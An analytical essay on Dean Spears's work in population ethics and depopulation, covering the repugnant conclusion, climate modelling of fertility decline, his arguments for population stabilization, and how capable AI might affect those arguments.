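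The argument is weaker when the benefits go to existing people. The repugnant conclusion bothered Parfit because it involved creating huge numbers of drab lives, and nobody creates any in these cases. They still raise the general problem of whether many tiny gains can outweigh a few enormous ones. Spears and Budolfson more or less accept this, since they think the problem was never specific to population ethics.

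The Center for Reducing Suffering disputes the claim to have covered every plausible view. It defends minimalist views, on which happiness can't make up for somebody else's suffering, so no number of barely good lives can justify creating terrible ones. This objection seems right, but minimalists usually have to accept that an empty world is at least as good as any other, which many people will find harder to believe than anything Parfit described.

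The most important gap in the argument is the step from "every view has some repugnant implication" to "repugnance can't help us choose". Views could differ in how often they have such implications, or in how realistic the cases are. The total view implies the repugnant conclusion whoever else exists, while the average view implies it only when the other people are badly off. The example with 10,000 people partly answers this objection, because it shows that the average view also has repugnant implications in cases where the total view has none. Spears and Budolfson have shown that no view avoids every such case, but not that all views are equally bad.

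### Twenty-nine authors agree on something

In the joint statement that Spears organised, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) make a more modest claim. They ask scholars to agree that implying the repugnant conclusion isn't enough to make a theory inadequate. They add that the difficulty of avoiding the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive.

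The statement does not endorse the repugnant conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy. It also takes no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable, so someone who considers it a serious flaw in a theory could sign. This helps explain how so many philosophers and economists agreed.

They agree for different reasons. Some distrust the intuition behind Parfit's case, because people are bad at grasping huge numbers and may picture a barely good life as a bad one. Others take the impossibility proofs as evidence that the conclusion is true. Some doubt that "a life worth living" has a definite enough meaning for the conclusion to be true or false. On some person-affecting views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, the larger population may be no worse if its members could never have had better lives.

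Another group thinks the conclusion may never matter in practice, because nobody will ever get to create a population like Parfit's. Spears and Budolfson had explored this kind of response with the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (2021). The paper opens with a passage from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, which holds that the choice between total and average wellbeing makes a great difference. It may not for many decisions, but it clearly did in the 2017 carbon paper, where the two approaches disagreed about whether a smaller population would be an improvement.

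When Spears (2021) announced the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers objected to the idea of such a statement. One agreed with every claim in it but thought publishing it was inappropriate. Others complained that it relied more on its authors' reputations than on new arguments and gave researchers little idea of what to do instead. One reader pointed out that nobody had surveyed the field, so 30 equally prominent scholars might have signed a statement saying the opposite.

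Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common where research affects policy, as in climate science. He also cited sanitation research, where he and others had worried that people were misunderstanding a few prominent randomised trials. This is a reasonable defence of the format, but the point about the survey is still valid. The 29 names are good evidence that serious scholars can find the repugnant conclusion tolerable, but only weak evidence of what most of the field thinks.

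### Asking other people

Spears has also looked beyond the views of professional philosophers. Many people are drawn to an asymmetry about having children, in which the prospect of a terrible life is a reason not to create a child, but the prospect of a good life is no reason to create one. The philosopher Jan Narveson described a similar view as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If he is right, it is a mistake to add up the wellbeing of people who might never exist, as the total view does.

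Spears studied these judgements with questionnaire experiments in *Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017) and *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019). In the later paper, few respondents supported the asymmetry. They tended to consider a child's prospect of a good life relevant to whether to create the child, and more reflective respondents were more likely to do so. This makes it harder to present the asymmetry as common sense, but doesn't show that it is false. People's views about one possible child are also a poor guide to what they would think about trillions of possible people.

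### Later theory

In much of his later work with PWI colleagues, Spears looks for premises that support one way of ranking populations without mentioning the repugnant conclusion. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, Spears and the economist Stéphane Zuber assume that one policy is at least as good as another if it would turn out at least as well whatever happens. They also assume, with some restrictions, that it is better to improve the prospects of people who are certain to exist. Neither assumption compares living with never existing, but together with some further axioms they imply that one should rank policies by their expected total wellbeing.

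Anyone who accepts those premises has to accept the repugnant conclusion too. Someone determined to reject that conclusion can reject a premise instead, but then has to say which one, and all of them seem fairly unobjectionable.

In another paper, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears criticise a proposal to add up the average wellbeing of each generation. The proposal was meant to fix a long-standing problem with the average view, which makes the value of having a child today depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. But adding averages can make an outcome look better when everyone in it is worse off. Suppose two people in the same generation have wellbeing 10 and 2, an average of 6. If they instead lived in different generations and had wellbeing 9 and 1, the two averages would add up to 10. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears argue that every view that adds up group averages has this kind of problem,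 except the ordinary total and average views. The average approach in the 2017 carbon paper seems to have it too, since it added up the averages of successive periods.

Some philosophers respond to all these puzzles by saying that populations of different sizes often can't be compared. Gustafsson and Spears show that utilitarians can't easily limit this incomparability to some cases. Given some standard axioms, if people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking, then either all populations of different sizes are comparable or none are. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and Spears find that anyone who accepts incomparability has to give up one of two very plausible principles about risk. One is that a gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. The other is that a gamble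 is better if it clearly improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's the same.

In his reply on the forum, Spears defended large collaborations across disciplines and described population ethics as a field that has always included economists as well as philosophers. In *Population Ethics and the Prospects for Fertility Policy as Climate Mitigation Policy*, Budolfson and Spears (2021) bring demography to a debate that philosophers had mostly conducted among themselves. They point out that even if birth and death rates moved to replacement level overnight, the population would still exceed 9 billion in 2060 because so many people today are young. Knowing this can help philosophers focus on choices that governments actually have.

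## Depopulation, the case for more people, and AI

Spears and Geruso build *After the Spike* on a forecast that the world's population will peak this century and then shrink, generation after generation. The number of births already peaked in 2012, at about 146 million, but the population is still growing because people live longer and so many of them are young. In *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Spears went through the UN's projections, in which the world's birth rate falls from 2.3 children per woman now to two in 2064 and the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084. In *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, he noted that other forecasters expect the peak a decade or two sooner.

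What happens after that depends on how far below two the birth rate settles. In the United States it is 1.6. If the whole world had that rate, every two adults would have 1.6 children, so each generation would be 0.8 times the size of the last. From 10 billion, the population would fall to 8 billion, then 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 and finally 3.3 billion after five generations, or about 150 years:

10 billion × 0.8⁵ ≈ 3.3 billion.

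Three more generations would bring the world population to 1.7 billion, which is close to Spears's rough figure of 2 billion people in 300 years. At China's current rate of about one child per woman, five generations would leave about 300 million. Fewer than 5 million people were alive ten thousand years ago, so on a long enough graph the rise and fall would look like the spike in the book's title.

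The long-term projections that Spears and colleagues published in *PLOS One* in 2024 include scenarios where birth rates recover and others where they stay low. A return to two children per woman would stop the population decline but not reverse it. In the example above, a recovery two generations after the peak would leave the population at about 6.4 billion, and one after five generations would leave it at 3.3 billion.

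Spears thinks birth rates are unlikely to recover by themselves. Two thirds of people now live in countries with birth rates below two children per woman, including India, and Latin America as a whole is at 1.8. In 26 countries, the average number of children women have over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9, and it hasn't returned to two in any of them. That is good evidence against a quick rebound, but weaker evidence about the year 2200, since most of these countries have had low birth rates for only a generation or two.

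People often object that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually outnumber everyone else. Spears, Kuruc and colleagues replied in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* (*Demography*, 2022). To keep growing, such a group has to keep its children as members and keep its birth rate high. If its women average three children but one child in three leaves, the group doesn't grow, because only two children per woman stay. The Catholics of Quebec had very large families in the mid-twentieth century, but then many left the church and those who stayed had fewer children.

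The modest claim in the paper's title seems right. But a single group that kept both its members and its birth rate would be enough to restore population growth within a few centuries. Spears accepts that he can't rule this out, and the possibility matters more the further ahead he forecasts.

### The climate, in 2015 and 2025

Many people welcome depopulation because they expect it to help the environment, and Spears once seemed to agree. In his 2015 letter, *Smaller human population in 2100 could importantly reduce the risk of climate catastrophe*, he asked what difference it would make if a billion fewer people were alive in 2100. But he wrote in the abstract that whether to aim for a smaller population depended on the costs, the alternatives and the kind of policy, and he warned that some past efforts had done considerable harm. He preferred improvements in health, education and women's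 status, which might lead parents to choose smaller families.

By 2021 he was more sceptical. Budolfson and Spears modelled a world with no other climate policy in which birth and death rates moved to replacement level immediately. Warming peaked at 6.4°C instead of 7.1°C. The reduction was large, but 6.4°C would still be disastrous, so they concluded that lower fertility could not be the core of a climate policy.

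Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, which Spears co-wrote, put the difference below a tenth of a degree. They explain why with a simple formula. Warming depends on all the carbon dioxide people ever emit, which is roughly

past emissions + *E* ÷ (*d* − *g*),

where *E* is this year's emissions, *d* is the yearly rate at which emissions per person fall, and *g* is the growth rate of the population. Past emissions equal about 50 years' worth at today's rate. If emissions per person fall by 1.8 percent a year and the population shrinks by 0.2 percent, future emissions come to 1 ÷ 0.02, or another 50 years' worth. If the population instead stopped shrinking immediately, they would come to 1 ÷ 0.018, or about 56. The total would rise from 100 to 106, because by the time the two populations differ much in size, each person emits far less.

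For their main estimates, Budolfson and colleagues used DICE, the model from the 2017 carbon-price paper, to compare two futures. In the first, the population follows the UN's projection and keeps falling after 2100. In the second, every country with a birth rate below replacement jumps to replacement at once, and the population eventually settles at about 13.5 billion. By 2200, the second future has 6 billion more people than the first. The second future is wildly unrealistic, but they chose it to make the climate harm from more people as large as possible.

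| Emissions | Warming by 2200 with depopulation | Warming by 2200 with stabilization |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 4.17°C | 4.25°C |
| Worst case | 5.89°C | 6.36°C |

Spears was answering a partly different question in 2025. The letter was about whether governments should aim for a smaller population, and the paper is about how much warming the coming decline will prevent. But the questions overlap. According to *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (Kuruc 2026), the stabilized population is 17 percent larger than the shrinking one in 2100. That gap is well over the billion people in the letter, and with current policies it has almost no effect on the temperature. So Spears seems to have changed his mind about the size of the effect, probably because the outlook for emissions improved. He and his co-authors write that their result would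 not have held half a century ago, and that progress in cutting emissions has sped up considerably in the past few years.

The worst case is closer to what the letter warned about. Kuruc, who also worked on the 2025 paper, estimates the extra warming in that case at up to a third of a degree and considers it probably inconsequential in a world already six degrees hotter. The paper's revised figure is 0.47 degrees, and his conclusion seems too relaxed. Damage in DICE rises with the square of the temperature, so going from 5.89 to 6.36 degrees does nearly three times as much extra harm as an equal rise from two degrees. Budolfson and colleagues have a better defence, which is that even in this scenario people in the larger population are eventually richer after paying for the damage.

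They also point out that the effect could reverse. If people learn to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, the amount to remove will be the same however many people are alive, and a larger population could share the cost.

### Three arguments for stabilization

Spears prefers that the population stabilize, with births and deaths roughly in balance, and he takes no position on whether that should happen at 8 billion, 4 billion or fewer. A stable population of any size needs a birth rate of about two children per woman.

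His most important argument is that good lives have value. Most people are glad to be alive, and future people with good lives probably would be too, so a future with far fewer of them lacks something valuable. Over time, the difference in the number of lives becomes very large. If a generation has 10 billion people and each later generation is 0.8 times as large as the one before, the later generations total at most 40 billion people. A world with a steady 4 billion people per generation would pass that total after ten generations and keep adding to it.

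This argument depends on counting the wellbeing of people who might never exist, as total utilitarians do. Anyone who cares only about average wellbeing, or only about people who will exist anyway, can reject it. It also doesn't show that stabilization is best, because if more good lives are better, a growing population might be better still. Spears can fairly say that nobody knows enough to name an ideal size, but then the argument supports only the claim that stabilization is better than depopulation, which is all he and Geruso claim.

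Population Matters' charge of ideology is partly fair here, since this argument rests on a value judgement, though Spears acknowledges this. His other two arguments are testable claims about benefits to everyone else.

One argument concerns fixed costs, the costs of doing something at all. A baker won't make a pie for one customer who wants a slice. A hospital can employ a specialist in a rare disease only if enough people nearby have it, and a bus route or a sewer needs enough users to pay for it. Goods often exist because other people want them too, so Spears thinks it is a mistake to see those people only as competitors for a fixed supply.

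He often illustrates this with cities, which offer more restaurants, flights and medical care than small towns. But people in a shrinking world could still move to cities, and a city of 5 million can support the same hospital whether the world contains 10 billion people or 3 billion. The argument is much stronger for things with a worldwide market, such as a drug for a disease that affects one person in 5 million, because a smaller world population means fewer patients wherever people live.

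The other argument is that more people make more discoveries, which everyone can use. Only one child can take a given antibiotic pill, but the formula can still be used to treat the next child. Doctors and nurses in Colombia developed kangaroo mother care, and nurses in Bahraich can use it without preventing Colombians from doing so. Spears counts the small improvements people make at work as well as formal research.

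Budolfson and colleagues put this into their model with a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of productivity = *α* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

Here *L* is the number of workers, *A* is how productive the economy already is, and *α* sets the scale. They use *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3.1, so each further improvement is harder to find. In the long run, doubling the workforce multiplies productivity by 2^(1/3.1), an increase of about 25 percent.

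These gains come slowly. In the model, productivity in the stabilized world is about 3 percent higher than in the shrinking one by 2100, and more than 10 percent higher by 2200. For the first few decades, income per person is lower than in the shrinking world because the extra children don't work yet. *How do declining fertility and climate change interact?* (2025), a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that the timing argument also implies that falling fertility won't be a major problem for a long while. That seems correct, and Spears partly agrees, since he describes depopulation as a reason to start research now rather than as a crisis.

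More people also have to share the world's land, minerals and water. Kuruc estimates that a population 1 percent smaller would raise income per person by only 0.05 percent by leaving more of these resources for each person, because owners of natural resources receive just 2.5 to 7.5 percent of the world's income. But this method can count only resources that earn somebody money, so it leaves out wild animals and most of what people value in undeveloped land, which environmentalists care about at least as much as income. Spears replies to environmental concerns generally by arguing that policy matters more than population size. Since 2013 China has added about 50 million people and cut its particle pollution by more than half. His argument works well for air pollution, which can be reduced by changing how people burn fuel, but less well for habitat that people occupy.

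### Growth with fewer young people

In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues present the most serious recent evidence against the economic part of Spears's case. They found that countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in GDP per working-age adult, and that American local labour markets with lower birth rates had faster wage growth. They found no harm to total GDP or earnings. More schooling, more women in paid work and the shift away from farming did not explain the pattern.

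Their explanation is that firms respond to a shortage of young workers by inventing and adopting labour-saving technology. Lower birth rates went with more labour-saving patents and high-tech activity across countries and regions, and with faster productivity growth across countries and industries. To separate the effect of age from that of population size, Acemoglu and colleagues used differences in military and civilian deaths in the Second World War. They concluded that the loss of young people drives the effect, rather than a smaller population.

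This is evidence against the view that low birth rates must slow innovation. In Spears's model, the number of people determines how many ideas they have, but the incentive to look for ideas clearly matters too. A depopulating world would be permanently short of young workers, so that incentive might persist.

The paper doesn't refute Spears, though. Ideas cross borders, so a country with few births can use inventions from everywhere else. Comparing countries can show which adopt technology fastest, but not whether the whole world would discover less with fewer people. The birth rates the paper studies also fell during seven decades when the world's population was growing quickly. And GDP per working-age adult leaves out the cost of supporting more retired people, so income per person could do worse. The finding that population size was not the driver helps Spears a little, since his argument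 is about size.

John Seager of the campaign group Population Connection cites the paper's result as support for a less crowded planet in *President's Note, September 2026* (2026). The paper supports a narrower claim, that countries have coped well with falling birth rates so far and that predictions of near-term economic trouble are probably too gloomy.

### Free choice, and no known policy

Spears opposes abortion bans and other coercion over childbearing, including the forced sterilisations of India's Emergency in the 1970s, when the government wanted fewer births. He and Geruso advocate only a future in which people in free societies choose to have two children on average. He wants parenting to become easier and fairer, and says fathers in particular should do more of it.

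As evidence that abortion bans don't raise birth rates, Spears points to Texas. After repeated laws against abortion, its birth rate in 2023 was 1.8, lower than in any year before the pandemic. Birth rates have been falling almost everywhere, so this shows only that the laws didn't reverse the trend, not what effect they had. Spears and the economist Nicholas Lawson go further in a paper listed on the Population Wellbeing Initiative's *New to PWI's Research?* page. They argue that restricting abortion can lower the number of children women have over their lifetimes.

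More generous policies haven't restored birth rates either. Denmark's rate is 1.5 and Sweden's is 1.4, despite their subsidised childcare, and women who win lotteries don't have larger families than other players. Cash may persuade people to have a child sooner, but they tend to have the same number in the end. Spears told James Pethokoukis, who hosts a podcast on economic growth, that "nobody has a turnkey solution."

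Nobody knows why birth rates are falling, which is part of the difficulty. Spears points out that they fell before modern contraception, and that they are low in India, where most people are religious, nearly everyone marries young and few women have paid jobs. He and Geruso suggest that the rest of life has improved, so having a child means giving up more. But he acknowledges that this is close to a tautology, since economists would describe almost any decision to have fewer children that way.

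Spears takes hope from climate policy. Sixty years ago, scientists and some politicians knew about global warming but had no practical alternative to fossil fuels. Decades of research then produced cheap solar power and batteries. Depopulation is about sixty years away, which leaves a similar amount of time for research. However, the comparison makes depopulation seem easier to solve than it is, because climate scientists in the 1960s already knew that carbon dioxide was the cause of warming.

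In November 2026, Geruso wrote in the *New York Times* about how to prepare for depopulation. RealClearPolitics' *Depopulation Forces Hard Choices. We're Not Prepared* (2026) lists him as the only author, so Spears does not seem to have co-written the article.

### What AI would change

On Hear This Idea in 2025, the host asked Spears what would remain of his case if AI could replace human researchers. Spears granted that AI may have ideas, "which means we don't need people to have ideas." But he thought it could also complement people by making each of them more productive, as spreadsheets did. In that case extra people would be worth more. He likewise told Pethokoukis that if AI makes people more productive, having fewer of them is a bigger loss.

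How much a smaller population would reduce research depends on whether AI can substitute for people. Suppose AI supplies nine units of research effort for every one that people supply. If the two are interchangeable, halving the number of people cuts total research by only 5 percent. If research is instead proportional to the square root of the product of human and AI effort, halving the number of people cuts it by 29 percent, however much AI there is.

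By late 2026 AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics and doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, so Spears's concession is no longer hypothetical. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones gives some support to the idea that AI complements people. He expects AI may well speed up growth, but "weak links", the tasks only people can do, will delay the largest gains. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. While such tasks remain, more people could mean more progress.

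Spears's model shows a productivity gain of just 3 percent by 2100, with most of the benefit coming later. His argument about ideas therefore matters much only if human researchers are still a bottleneck more than seventy years from now. That is hard to believe given what AI can already do, and AI weakens this argument more than it weakens his others.

Spears thinks the argument about fixed costs still holds with AI, because AI may not add demand for the things people want. A bakery run by robots still needs customers. But AI could lower fixed costs. If developing a drug costs $100 million and each patient brings in $10,000, it takes 10,000 patients to pay for it. If AI cuts the cost to $10 million, 1,000 patients are enough. So a smaller population might lose much less variety than he expects, even if AI never buys anything.

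AI affects the argument about good lives least. Pleasant experiences need somebody to have them, and Spears says AI would change this argument only if it could enjoy things in a way that matters morally. If AI makes human lives better, it is a greater loss when those lives never happen. He has always called this his most important argument, and with capable AI, his case may depend almost entirely on it. That would make his case less persuasive to people who don't already think extra good lives make the world better.

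AI could also make the forecast wrong. Spears accepts that if machines took all the trouble out of raising children, birth rates would probably rise. But he suspects parents would still have plenty to do, and that AI might offer other pleasures that compete with having children.

All of these comments are about AI in relation to economics and family life. Spears does not appear to have published a view on AI safety or how governments should regulate AI. EconPapers' *Details about Dean Spears* lists no papers on AI, though the list is incomplete and he last updated it in April 2025.
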